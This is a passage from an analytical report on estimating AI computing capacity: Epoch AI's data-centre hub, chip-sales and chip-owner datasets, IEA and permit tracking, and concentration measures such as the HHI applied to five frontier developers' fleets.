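Satellites can't see the chips. When no company has disclosed them, Epoch AI assumes that a site contains the chips its owner was buying about three months before the site opened. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, this means a mixture of two generations of Google's own TPUs. For a Microsoft site that opened by mid-2025, it means NVIDIA's B200. The number of chips then follows from the power:

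Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads account for the rest of the server and for equipment outside it. For NVIDIA's GB200 systems, they multiply to about 1.74.

In March 2026 the hub listed the first two buildings at Abilene as having 206 MW of IT power. At 2,090 watts per GB200, that is enough for about 98,600 chips, or 249,000 H100e. The hub's figure is 254,674 H100e, 2% higher. If the buildings held H100s instead, the same power would support about 142,000 H100e, 44% less than the hub's figure. An accurate estimate of a site's power can therefore still lead to a poor estimate of its computing capacity if the chip type is wrong.

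Even disclosed chip counts can be misread. NVIDIA's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, but companies that announce 50,000 GB200 chips usually mean 50,000 GPUs. Taking such an announcement literally would double the estimate of the site's capacity.

According to Epoch AI's *Records*, each entry in the hub for a batch of chips shows whether the type and number come from a company or from an estimate. The hub labels entries for owners and users as confident, likely or speculative. Anyone who calculates shares from the data can check how much the result changes without the speculative entries.

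### How large the errors are

Epoch AI could compare its cooling model with a known cooling capacity in only two cases, and both estimates were almost exact. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that value. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so the model's estimates would probably be less accurate for new sites. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the estimate, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large.

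Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site listed at 1,000 MW would have an 80% chance of having a true IT power between about 710 and 1,400 MW.

Comparisons between two sites are less certain than the individual estimates. If the two errors are independent and roughly log-normal (as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low), the 80% range for the ratio is a factor of 1.4^√2, or about 1.6, in either direction. Epoch AI now puts SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW and Amazon's New Carlisle at 1,037 MW. On these assumptions, there is still about a 30% chance that New Carlisle is larger. Independent errors partly cancel out when an owner's sites are added up, but errors in a shared assumption, such as the PUE, do not.

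The figures also differ between Epoch AI's own pages. Its November ranking gave Colossus 2 only 946 MW. It also left Meta's Prometheus out of the top five by computing capacity, while the hub's main page puts it fourth with 770,000 H100e. The omission now looks more like a gap in the ranking than a lowered estimate by Epoch AI, so Meta may have briefly held the record in 2026 after all. Users of the data should note the page and access date.

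The hub's "current" figures may also include unconfirmed projections, because each is the latest value up to the present date in a timeline that can include projected values. At Abilene, the entry for 24 March 2026 lists two buildings as operational. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete, but fewer cars were parked beside them, and building 6 still had no chillers. The current figure of 824 MW is exactly four times the 206 MW for two buildings, so it corresponds to all eight running. Some of that capacity may be a projection whose date has passed without anyone confirming it.

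When Epoch AI launched the hub, it forecast when several sites would reach 1 GW of facility power, and later data suggests that some of these dates were too early:

- New Carlisle was due in January 2026. In February it had less than 490,000 H100e, because Prometheus took the record with that number. At the site's present ratio of power to computing, this would have needed less than 0.75 GW. It probably passed 1 GW in March, when it had 690,000 H100e.
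- Prometheus was due in May. The hub now gives it 676 MW of IT power, which is below 1 GW of facility power even with a PUE of 1.4.
- Abilene was due in July and seems to have been on time, but only if all eight buildings were really running by then.

A delay of a few months matters little when counting owners but more when studying grid delays, because a site can look late only because the forecast was too optimistic.

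### What the hub misses

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the hub covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The world total comes from Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, so errors in those estimates affect the coverage figure. If unlisted sites had the same computing capacity per megawatt as listed ones, the hub's 15.7 GW of IT power would imply about 34 GW worldwide, with an interval of 20 to 52 GW.

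Such low coverage makes it hard to calculate any owner's share. Suppose an owner has 20% of the capacity in the hub. Its share of the world total could be anywhere from about 9%, if it owns nothing elsewhere, to 63%, if it owns all the capacity the hub leaves out. Neither extreme is realistic, but the site data alone isn't enough to work out the true share.

The gaps are also systematic. Sites below 100 MW are less likely to make the news, and together they could hold a lot of chips. Missing them matters little for counting sites that could host a frontier run today, since the largest known run would have needed a little over 200 MW of H100s, but it matters more for measuring whole fleets. Epoch AI's cooling model also doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. One such building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips, so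 the hub may understate Amazon's share unless other sources, such as permits, fill the gap.

Most of the sites are in the United States, and five states (Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa) account for 37 of the 99. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to reduce the imbalance, and in November 2026 it published a study of a Huawei site at Horinger in northern China. But permits are often harder to find outside the United States, and a country's share of the listed sites is a poor guide to its share of AI computing.

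Tenants are harder to identify than owners. In the version of the hub with 96 sites, Epoch AI names a chip owner for 86 sites and a user for 71. It can record a different user for each batch of chips at a site, but 35% of these batch records name no user. Cloud companies often keep rental arrangements secret, and satellite images don't show who is renting the chips. This is the most serious gap in the data for developers that rent nearly all their computing, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

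Growth in coverage can also look like growth in the industry. The hub started with 13 US sites that had about 15% of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI listed 75 sites in August 2026 and 86 by September, with 44% coverage, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An increase from 15% to 46% would have tripled the hub's total even if no chips had been added anywhere. Measuring real changes requires following the same sites over time, or reconstructing the past capacity of newly added sites from older images. The hub's timelines make this possible for many sites.

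### GPU Clusters and longer trends

The main advantage of the GPU Clusters dataset is that it goes back further than the hub. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the Epoch AI paper behind the 9 GW extrapolation for 2030, used 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Their computing performance doubled every nine months, while hardware cost and power both doubled every year. Companies' share of total performance rose rapidly, and the share of governments and universities fell. The hub would not show that change because it mostly covers sites that opened in 2024 or later.

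The paper also finds that the United States had about 75% of the total performance in the dataset, and China about 15%. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* used a version of the same dataset with 786 entries from 2010 to 2025. Only 482 had both a confirmed location and a performance figure, and among these the US share was 77.6% and China's 10.8%. The US share is similar in both analyses, but China's is almost a third lower in the second, so the choice of entries affects the estimated shares.

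Both results apply only to the clusters in the dataset, which Epoch AI has estimated account for just 10–20% of global GPU cluster performance. The dataset relies on announcements, so it misses clusters that companies or governments keep secret. Chinese operators may have had stronger reasons for secrecy than American ones since export controls began. If so, the data would understate China's share.

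Figures from the two Epoch AI datasets are also hard to combine. The copy that Visuals for Humans used measures performance with 16-bit numbers, while the hub uses 8-bit numbers. Power figures may not match either. The paper gives 300 MW for Colossus 1 in March 2025, when it had 200,000 chips. If these were all H100s, Epoch AI's current method would give 291 MW of IT power and about 407 MW of facility power, so the paper's figure is closer to IT power. Comparing it with a newer site's facility power would exaggerate the growth in power.

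### The IEA's satellite tracking

The IEA appears to provide a separate check on the hub's data. According to Asianet Newsable, its *World Energy Outlook 2026* puts the "inferred potential capacity" of 93 purpose-built AI data centres at 17 GW in September 2026, and at about 50 GW once they are complete. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) reports that these centres had less than 2 GW two years earlier.

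Epoch AI's total for its 99 sites, 15.7 GW of IT power or 20.4 GW of facility power, is close to the IEA's, although the press reports don't specify which kind of power the IEA measured. The match is weak confirmation because both organisations look for the same conspicuous sites, and both could miss a large data centre that had no visible cooling equipment.

The IEA's growth figures are harder to interpret. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) reported that the capacity of AI factories, the IEA's term for these sites, had "more than tripled" in 18 months. The later report put growth at tenfold in the 24 months to September. Both periods began in autumn 2024. If the two figures refer to the same sites and "more than tripled" means a little over three, capacity must have tripled again within about five months. The IEA more likely added sites, changed its method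 or used older data for the April report.

The IEA also tracks on-site generation, and found in the same April report that only about a fifth of US projects for gas-fired power at data centres had begun clearing land or building. An announced power plant is therefore weak evidence that a site will have electricity soon, as is a request in a grid connection queue.

### Permit trackers and commercial data

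Permits can reveal a planned site before there is anything to photograph. UnGovr's tracker, computecompute.org, draws on air permits and environmental reviews in California, air permits and land-use approvals in Virginia, and planning records in Ireland. It also includes compliance records from the US Environmental Protection Agency and, for some Virginia counties, the registered owner of each plot. Every record links to its source.

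This helps with studying rules that ration power, because an approval has a date and an applicant. But the applicant is often a landlord or a utility rather than an AI developer. The tracker also uses Epoch AI's two datasets as its baseline for large AI sites, so it can't be used to check them independently. UnGovr consults the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's open atlas of data centres to find sites, but doesn't republish its data.

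Permits and announcements can also be wrong about timing. In a report, the Federation of American Scientists compared them with satellite images of two sites, a data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and SpaceXAI's Colossus in Memphis. It found activity in the images that didn't match the companies' statements, and concluded that construction schedules, permits and company publications aren't reliable enough on their own. Someone who had worked on Epoch AI's hub wrote the report, so it isn't an independent assessment of the method.

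Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz were more sceptical in late 2024. According to the report, they argued that satellite images are of limited use because they reveal little about the number of chips, their type or how much power they use. Epoch AI's results have weakened the objection about power, since most of its power estimates seem to be accurate to within a factor of 1.4. The objection about chips still largely holds, because Epoch AI usually infers their number and type from the site's power and the owner's purchases.

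SemiAnalysis covers about fifty times as many facilities as Epoch AI's hub. It draws on satellite images, permits, property records and power use, and sells the results to companies. It publishes only selected findings, such as a video about the ten largest AI data centres, so outsiders can't check individual estimates or repeat a calculation with different assumptions. Aterio, another commercial data provider, reported the Goodnight data centre before Epoch AI added it to the hub, but its full dataset isn't public either. Commercial data may well be better than the free alternatives, particularly for smaller sites, but a concentration figure based on it is hard to verify.

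### Official records

Governments could collect much of this information directly. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports on large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. The initial threshold was 1e20 operations per second in one location, or about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision and 100,000 at 16-bit. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalised a rule for regular reporting. The reports would have gone to the government, so they wouldn't necessarily have improved the public datasets.

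The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use and other figures every year. The reports go into a European database, but the public sees only totals for each country and for the EU. These totals could help measure how much power data centres use in each country, but they don't show which companies use it.

The US Energy Information Administration publishes electricity sales by broad class of customer, so these figures don't identify individual data centres. The agency has also run pilot surveys of data centres, but a survey of energy use doesn't need to record AI chips or tenants, the two things site datasets most often lack.

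The IEA has called for technology companies to disclose their energy consumption more systematically, and found that open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. Metered electricity use would be a valuable check on satellite estimates. Epoch AI finds that a site's electricity use typically averages 60–80% of its capacity, so meter readings would still need some interpretation.

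### What a dataset of training runs would need

A site's capacity limits how much training it can do. With 1.02 million H100e at 40% utilisation, Abilene could perform about 7e27 FLOP in 100 days of 8-bit training, or 14 times the total used to train Grok 4. But its entry in the hub would be the same whether the site was used for one enormous run, dozens of small experiments or only serving customers.

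Epoch AI has a separate database of more than 3,200 AI models, with their training computation and hardware where known. What is missing is a link between the two: for each training run, the site or sites where it took place. A full record would need:

- the developer, the model, and the start and end dates of each stage of training
- the sites, with the type and number of chips that the run used at each
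- the owner of those chips and the length of the developer's lease
- the number format, the utilisation and the time lost to failures
- the total FLOP, with pretraining and reinforcement learning listed separately

Reflection's report on Beam already includes much of this, so publishing it is feasible. The leading developers have more to lose from publishing it, because the details would help competitors estimate their costs and methods.

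Better monitoring from outside can't fully replace disclosure. The IEA notes that an AI data centre's load can swing by more than half its capacity within a second, but that both training and serving customers cause large, rapid swings. Telling the two activities apart would take detailed power data that utilities and site operators rarely publish, and even those data wouldn't identify the tenant.

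Researchers could study the number of frontier developers with a much shorter record. If each developer disclosed only the sites, number of chips and dates of its largest run, researchers could see whether newcomers were training on rented chips and whether runs were spreading across several sites. They could also compare each run with the power available when it began, to tell developers that were waiting for electricity from those that had the capacity but used it for something else.

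## Public estimates of who owns and who uses AI chips

Adding up a developer's sites in Epoch AI's data-centre hub doesn't give its share of the world's AI chips. The hub covers less than half of world capacity, and many of its records name no user. Another approach is to start from the companies that sell the chips, because there are few of them and most publish their revenue. Epoch AI has built three datasets, each of which draws on the earlier ones:

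- AI Chip Sales (January 2026) estimates how many chips each company has sold, mostly from its revenue.
- AI Chip Owners (April 2026) divides those chips among the buyers.
- AI Chip Users (September 2026) estimates how much computing capacity five frontier developers have for research, training and serving customers, whether they own it or rent it.

The third dataset is the most relevant to the number of frontier developers, but also the least certain. It covers only US developers so far. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) attributes this mainly to the organisation's greater familiarity with the US industry.

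### From revenue to chips

For most chips, the number sold is estimated by dividing revenue by average price. NVIDIA reports its revenue from computing products every quarter, which totalled $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch AI subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, splits the rest between chip generations using NVIDIA's remarks to investors, and divides each generation's revenue by an estimated price per chip.

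Estimates of how many chips NVIDIA has sold depend heavily on the assumed price per chip. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of NVIDIA's revenue up to October 2025 to the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200, excluding the versions made for China). That would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company sold 4 million by then, close to the 4.3 million that Epoch AI's model gives. For the newer Blackwell generation, the model gives 2.54 million, while Huang gave a figure of 6 million that counts the two halves of each chip separately, so it amounts to 3 million chips. Epoch AI hasn't fully explained the difference of about 15% between the two Blackwell figures.

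Counting Google's TPUs takes more guesswork. Google buys them from the chip company Broadcom, which had $20 billion of revenue from AI chips and networking in 2025. Broadcom has said custom chips make up about 65% of this, or $13 billion, and analysts think around 90% of that comes from Google. Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU from its manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 / (1 − 0.6), or $2,500. For the latest TPU in the data, this method gives a price of about $12,000. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same revenue.

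Such estimates can be far off. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based partly on the two large Amazon campuses in Epoch AI's data-centre hub. A month later Amazon said it had 1.4 million. The two campuses held about a million, so Epoch AI seems to have overestimated how many were elsewhere. The correction removed over 700,000 H100e from Amazon's total, more than SpaceXAI had in its two Colossus sites at the time.

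Estimates for Chinese chips range from very good to very rough. The chip designer Cambricon publishes the number of chips it sells, which was 117,436 in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts an estimated 7,204 small chips for other devices to get 110,232 AI chips, so it has little need to guess at prices. For Huawei, it relies on outside estimates, which for 2025 run from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI's own figure is close to SemiAnalysis's because that estimate is the most detailed.

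The first release of Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, on 8 January, put total sales at over 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Those chips alone would draw over 10 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Their data centres would draw roughly twice as much. Epoch AI's later figure for the end of 2025 is 20 million, mostly because it includes another quarter of sales. Most of the 90% intervals in *AI Chip Sales* run from about two thirds of the median to 1.5 times the median.

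### From chips to owners

The next step is to work out who bought the chips. Google and Amazon keep their own designs, so this is easy for TPUs and Trainium. It is harder for NVIDIA, which doesn't publish its sales to each customer. It has said that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from the hyperscalers, the largest owners of computing infrastructure: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. (In some quarters the figure leaves out Meta.)

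Epoch AI divides this half among the companies using analysts' estimates. Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia put Microsoft at about 19% of NVIDIA's total revenue in 2024. Data-centre products were 88% of that revenue, so Microsoft's share of them was just over 21%. Hyperscalers also pay less per chip than other customers. If they account for a share h of sales and get a discount d, the number of chips they get for their money is higher than average by a factor of

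(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With h at 50% and d between 5% and 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06.

These analysts provided no new estimates for 2025, although more than half of the computing capacity in the data was sold that year. Epoch AI extended the 2024 shares and checked them against the companies' capital spending. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue, it would have spent a smaller part of its capital budget on NVIDIA hardware in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI thought this unlikely during an AI expansion, so it raised Meta's share to about 13%. The adjustment is reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about what is plausible.

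Epoch AI combines these inputs by Monte Carlo sampling. It picks a value for each uncertain input from its plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The published estimate is the median result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. For Google at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates 1.23 million H100e of NVIDIA chips (0.95 to 1.58 million) and 3.73 million H100e of TPUs (3.07 to 4.55 million), with a median total of 4.98 million (4.25 to 5.85 million).

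The interval for the total is fairly narrow because the model treats the two errors as independent, so they partly cancel. If the two numbers were always too high or too low together, the interval would be about 4.0 to 6.1 million. Epoch AI acknowledges that independence is a simplification. An error in Google's overall spending would push both numbers the same way, while an error in how Google divided its spending would push them in opposite directions.

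Correlated errors also affect comparisons between owners. If Epoch AI's total for NVIDIA is 15% too high, its figures for Microsoft's and Meta's NVIDIA chips are too high by the same proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Epoch AI's *FAQ* therefore warns that two companies' intervals can overlap even when it's clear which company owns more.

The estimate for CoreWeave is much firmer because the company has published both its GPU count and its power. During 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW, or 1,472 watts per GPU. This is within about 1% of the 1,453 watts of IT power that Epoch AI calculates for an H100 from server specifications. The match is good evidence for the conversion between chips and megawatts used in these datasets.

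The Chip Owners data is meant to show who controls the chips, which isn't always the same as legal ownership. Epoch AI attributes all of Colossus 2 to SpaceXAI, although outside investors own part of it, and Meta's Hyperion will have a similar arrangement. Chips that a developer rents count as the cloud company's. On this basis, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70% of world capacity to the five hyperscalers and almost none to OpenAI and Anthropic.

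This is beginning to change for Anthropic. It has ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, and Epoch AI estimates that the gigawatt planned for 2026 would power about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. Counting all TPUs as Google's would then overstate Google's share.

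About a quarter of NVIDIA computing capacity belongs to "Other" owners, which would be over 3 million H100e. Many are smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. The category also includes projects backed by national governments, companies that buy chips for themselves, and research laboratories. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100e. Some of the chips may have been smuggled into China. These owners could be an important source of chips to rent for a newcomer such as Reflection, but there is little public data on who they are or whether they have capacity to spare.

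### OpenAI's gigawatts

The Chip Users dataset uses different evidence for each developer. The estimate for OpenAI is the simplest, because the company has disclosed its year-end total power for three years. The last column of the table is the estimated capacity divided by the disclosed power.

| End of year | Disclosed power | Estimated capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 |
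| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 917 |

Power grew about tenfold in two years and computing capacity about 17-fold, thanks to newer chips. The conversion for 2025 works as follows:

- The model starts with 1,900 MW and allows for rounding of up to 50 MW either way. It also allows for errors in OpenAI's own figure and for the 10% chance that it means facility power. The median result is 1,950 MW of IT power.
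- Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year were the same mix as NVIDIA's sales, after a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters. If 60% of the power of the chips NVIDIA sold was for H100s, then 60 of every 100 MW that OpenAI added went to H100s.
- Dividing each part by the IT power per chip gives the number of chips, which the model converts to H100e and adds to those from earlier years.

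The result is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. At 1,950 MW, that is about 890 H100e per MW, which is between the 690 for a fleet of only H100s and the 1,210 for a fleet of only GB200s. Rounding matters much more for the early years, because an error of 50 MW is a quarter of the 2023 figure but less than 3% of the 2025 figure.

Epoch AI checked these estimates against press reports of OpenAI's cloud spending. The $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent in 2025 implies 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year, 6% less than the power-based estimate. For 2024, the spending-based estimate is 506,000 H100e, almost a third more than the power-based one. Growth between the two years would be 3.2-fold based on spending and 4.5-fold based on power, so the 2025 level is better established than the growth rate.

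These figures probably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which could increase OpenAI's total by as much as 25%. Epoch AI does include the equivalent chips at Amazon, Google and Microsoft for Anthropic, which make up about 10% of its capacity, because Anthropic pays for them and counts all the revenue as its own, while OpenAI didn't pay for Microsoft's. This makes sense as accounting but distorts the comparison. OpenAI had about 1.5 times Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, based on the published medians. Leaving these chips out for both companies would make the ratio 1.6, and including them for both could raise it to 1.8.

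### Anthropic's capacity and its accounts

The estimate of 1.19 million H100e for Anthropic is based on a memo to investors from OpenAI, a competitor. The memo put Anthropic at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's own power. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year, $6.8 billion, was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggested that Anthropic might have added much of its capacity late in the year, or that its chips might be cheaper.

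Anthropic's IPO prospectus, published after the estimate, supports the first explanation. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $7.3 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives $2.33 billion for the first half of that year, which leaves about $5 billion for the second half.

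The prospectus doesn't establish how many chips Anthropic had. Press reports put its spending in early 2026 at about $3 billion a quarter, or $12 billion a year. That would be enough to rent about 1 million H100e at $1.34 per H100e-hour, the price Epoch AI assumes for Meta's cloud contracts. At the $1.95 it assumes Anthropic paid in 2024, the same spending would cover only 700,000, below the interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. The memo may therefore have overstated Anthropic's capacity, unless Amazon's Trainium chips are much cheaper to rent than NVIDIA's.

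### Why Google DeepMind's interval is so wide

Epoch AI puts Google DeepMind at 1.58 million H100e at the end of 2025, with an interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. The uncertainty comes mainly from how Google divides its chips. According to its finance chief, about half of the company's AI computing goes to Google Cloud. Some of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses, and some of the other half runs advertising and recommendation systems. The calculation has three steps:

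1. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e.
2. About 69% of this was running (55–88%), or 3.42 million.
3. DeepMind had about 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest. The average is 46% (32–67%), which gives 1.58 million.

If the errors in the three steps are independent, the widths of their intervals show how much each step contributes to the uncertainty in the final estimate. On a logarithmic scale, DeepMind's share accounts for about 63% of the variance, the proportion of chips running for 25%, and the number of chips Google owned for 12%. Better sales data would therefore narrow the final interval only slightly.

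Evidence about DeepMind's share of Google's computing is mixed. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone used about 40% of the total. Adding the computing that serves Gemini to consumers could bring DeepMind's share above half. If Google's cloud business uses the other half, little would remain for Google's other internal uses.

Meta's share is also hard to estimate because its AI laboratory shares the company's chips with the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI puts the laboratory's share at 33% to 80%, a range it calls "vibe-sy". SpaceXAI is much easier to estimate because SpaceX's filings describe its two main sites. The main doubt is whether a second batch of 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 had started running by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's pages give slightly different medians, 615,000 and 635,000 H100e.

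### Chips sold and chips running

A chip counts as sold when the maker records the revenue, often before anyone has put it in a server. If chips take one quarter to start running, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in use, according to Epoch AI. If they take two quarters, only 12 million were. OpenAI's 1.74 million would be 9% of the chips sold, but 11% or 15% of those in use, depending on the delay. Dividing a developer's working capacity by total sales therefore understates its share.

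There is little evidence on how long the delay lasts. CoreWeave reported about three months from delivery to earning money in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of the year. Power shortages can lengthen the delay, as can technical problems such as the overheating racks that held up many GB200s in early 2025. Epoch AI argues that customers would eventually stop buying chips they couldn't install, so continued strong sales suggest that there had been no severe shortage recently. This argument is stronger for the industry as a whole than for a single developer, because companies with power could buy the chips that others couldn't use.

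The Chip Owners figures are based on sales for most owners, but mostly on chips already running for SpaceXAI. This makes SpaceXAI look smaller relative to the hyperscalers than it is.

### Which figures to trust

Auditors check a listed company's annual accounts, but not normally the gigawatts or chip counts it announces alongside them. The table shows the best evidence for each estimate and the input most likely to be wrong.

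| Estimate | Best evidence | Weakest input |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's sales | Revenue in its accounts | Average prices |
| Google's TPUs | Broadcom's revenue | Google's share of it, and the price per chip |
| Amazon's Trainium2 | Amazon's count of 1.4 million | Whether all of them were running |
| Hyperscalers' NVIDIA chips | NVIDIA's statements about its largest customers | Analysts' shares for each company |
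| OpenAI | Its disclosed power | The mix of chips |
| Anthropic | Spending in its accounts | Power, from a competitor's memo |
| Google DeepMind | Google's statement on its cloud share | DeepMind's share of each half |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Meta's chip purchases | The laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX's filings | When new chips started running |

Anthropic's audited accounts show what it spent, but not how many chips it used. IBTimes UK reports that the total of its future computing commitments is redacted. Outside figures for its planned spending range from $518 billion (Reuters, based on an earlier draft) to roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Neither figure can be converted into a number of chips without prices and delivery dates.

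A developer could settle the public estimate of its chips by publishing how many of each type it had running on a given date, including rented ones, and whether the count includes chips that cloud companies use to serve its models. OpenAI already publishes power figures, so it would need to add little more than its mix of chips. If Google confirmed only that DeepMind had 46% of the company's working AI capacity, the interval for DeepMind would shrink from 1.0–2.5 million H100e to about 1.2–2.1 million.

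## Measures of concentration, and what the figures show

Epoch AI's estimates of the five developers' fleets are good enough to calculate how concentrated AI computing is, but the result depends heavily on the measure and on the total used to calculate each developer's share. The same five fleets can give a concentration index of about 2,220, which looks high, or about 325, which looks very low.

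### Five measures and how they can disagree

The simplest measure is a count of developers, which treats one with 1.7 million H100e the same as one with 0.6 million. The concentration ratio CR5 is the combined share of the five largest holders. It reflects their size, but not how that share is divided among the five.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) covers all holders and gives the large ones more weight. With each holder's share s in per cent,

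HHI = s₁² + s₂² + ... + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of all holders' percentage shares. It runs from near 0 to 10,000, the value when one holder has everything. A holder with 40% adds 1,600 points, while four holders with 10% each add 400 in total. Divided by 10,000, the index is the probability that two randomly chosen units (two H100e, for example) belong to the same holder.

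The effective number is the number of equal-sized holders that would give the same HHI, and it equals 10,000 divided by the HHI. An HHI of 2,500 therefore corresponds to four equal holders. Finally, an analyst can record how often the largest holder changes. If the largest holder swaps places with another company, the other four measures stay the same.

The next table applies the measures to four invented industries.

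| Shares | Count | CR5 | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm with 60%, four with 10% | 5 | 100% | 4,000 | 2.5 |
| Four firms with 25% | 4 | 100% | 2,500 | 4.0 |
| Five firms with 12%, forty with 1% | 45 | 60% | 760 | 13.2 |
| One firm with 40%, four with 5%, forty with 1% | 45 | 60% | 1,740 | 5.7 |

Suppose a small firm leaves the industry in the first row and the other four end up with equal shares, as in the second row. The number of firms falls from five to four, which suggests more concentration, but the HHI falls from 4,000 to 2,500, which suggests less. Both measures are correct, since there are fewer firms but the largest is much less dominant.

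The third and fourth rows have the same count and CR5, although the largest firm's share is 12% in one and 40% in the other. Only the HHI and the effective number show the difference.

### The five developers' fleets

The table shows Epoch AI's medians for the five developers in thousands of H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets. The shares are of the five developers' combined total.

| Developer | End of 2024 | Share | End of 2025 | Share | Points in the 2025 HHI |
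|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386 (276–485) | 26% | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) | 28% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 420 (214–775) | 29% | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) | 26% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 209 (145–298) | 14% | 1,190 (842–1,717) | 19% | 377 |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 248 (124–480) | 17% | 996 (606–1,638) | 16% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 203 (171–237) | 14% | 615 (551–700) | 10% | 101 |
| Total | 1,466 | 100% | 6,127 | 100% | 2,219 |

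The HHI for the end of 2025 is about 2,220, and the effective number of developers is 4.5. Five equal fleets would give an HHI of 2,000, so the five developers are closer to equal than to having one dominant leader. Using Epoch AI's other median for SpaceXAI, 635,000 H100e, lowers the HHI by only 8 points.

The same calculation for the end of 2024 gives 2,195, or an effective number of 4.6. The index barely changed during a year in which the combined fleet grew more than fourfold. This was partly because Anthropic's gain of about five percentage points made the shares more equal, while SpaceXAI's loss of about four made them less equal. For 2023, Epoch AI has an estimate only for OpenAI, so the index can't be calculated.

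The 2024 figures are less reliable than those for 2025. Epoch AI calls its assumption about DeepMind's share of Google's chips that year "a fairly unprincipled guess". It also based its Anthropic estimate on spending for 2024 but on power for 2025, so some of Anthropic's apparent growth may come from the change in method. If OpenAI's power-based estimate for 2024 is replaced with the spending-based one of 506,000 H100e, that year's index rises to about 2,300, and concentration falls slightly in 2025 instead of rising slightly.

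OpenAI may have overtaken DeepMind during 2025. DeepMind's fleet had the larger median estimate in 2024 and OpenAI's in 2025, but their intervals overlap widely in both years. If the errors are independent and roughly log-normal, there is about a 60% chance that OpenAI's fleet was larger at the end of 2025, and a similar chance that DeepMind's was larger at the end of 2024. If the spending-based estimate is used for 2024, OpenAI leads in both years. Satellite images are much better evidence of which site is largest than these estimates are of which developer has the largest fleet.

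The index also depends on which developers it includes. The data leave out Chinese developers, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) names these five as the developers with the most computing capacity in 2025 and 2026. That seems likely, because Chinese companies together owned about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, or roughly 1 million H100e. A single Chinese developer would have needed more than 60% of that capacity to match SpaceXAI, unless it also rented a lot of computing abroad or had smuggled chips.

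A somewhat smaller sixth developer is quite possible, however. Adding one with 400,000 H100e to the 2025 figures would lower the HHI from 2,219 to 1,993. That drop is much larger than the change between 2024 and 2025, yet it would come only from adding a developer to the list.

### How large a change would be visible

The intervals show how far the index could be from its true value. The simplest check is to recalculate the index with one developer's estimate set to each end of its interval in turn and the others kept at their medians, then repeat this for each developer.

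| Developer moved | HHI at the low end | HHI at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2,160 | 2,333 |
| Google DeepMind | 2,219 | 2,449 |
| Anthropic | 2,283 | 2,227 |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 2,341 | 2,187 |
| SpaceXAI | 2,246 | 2,188 |

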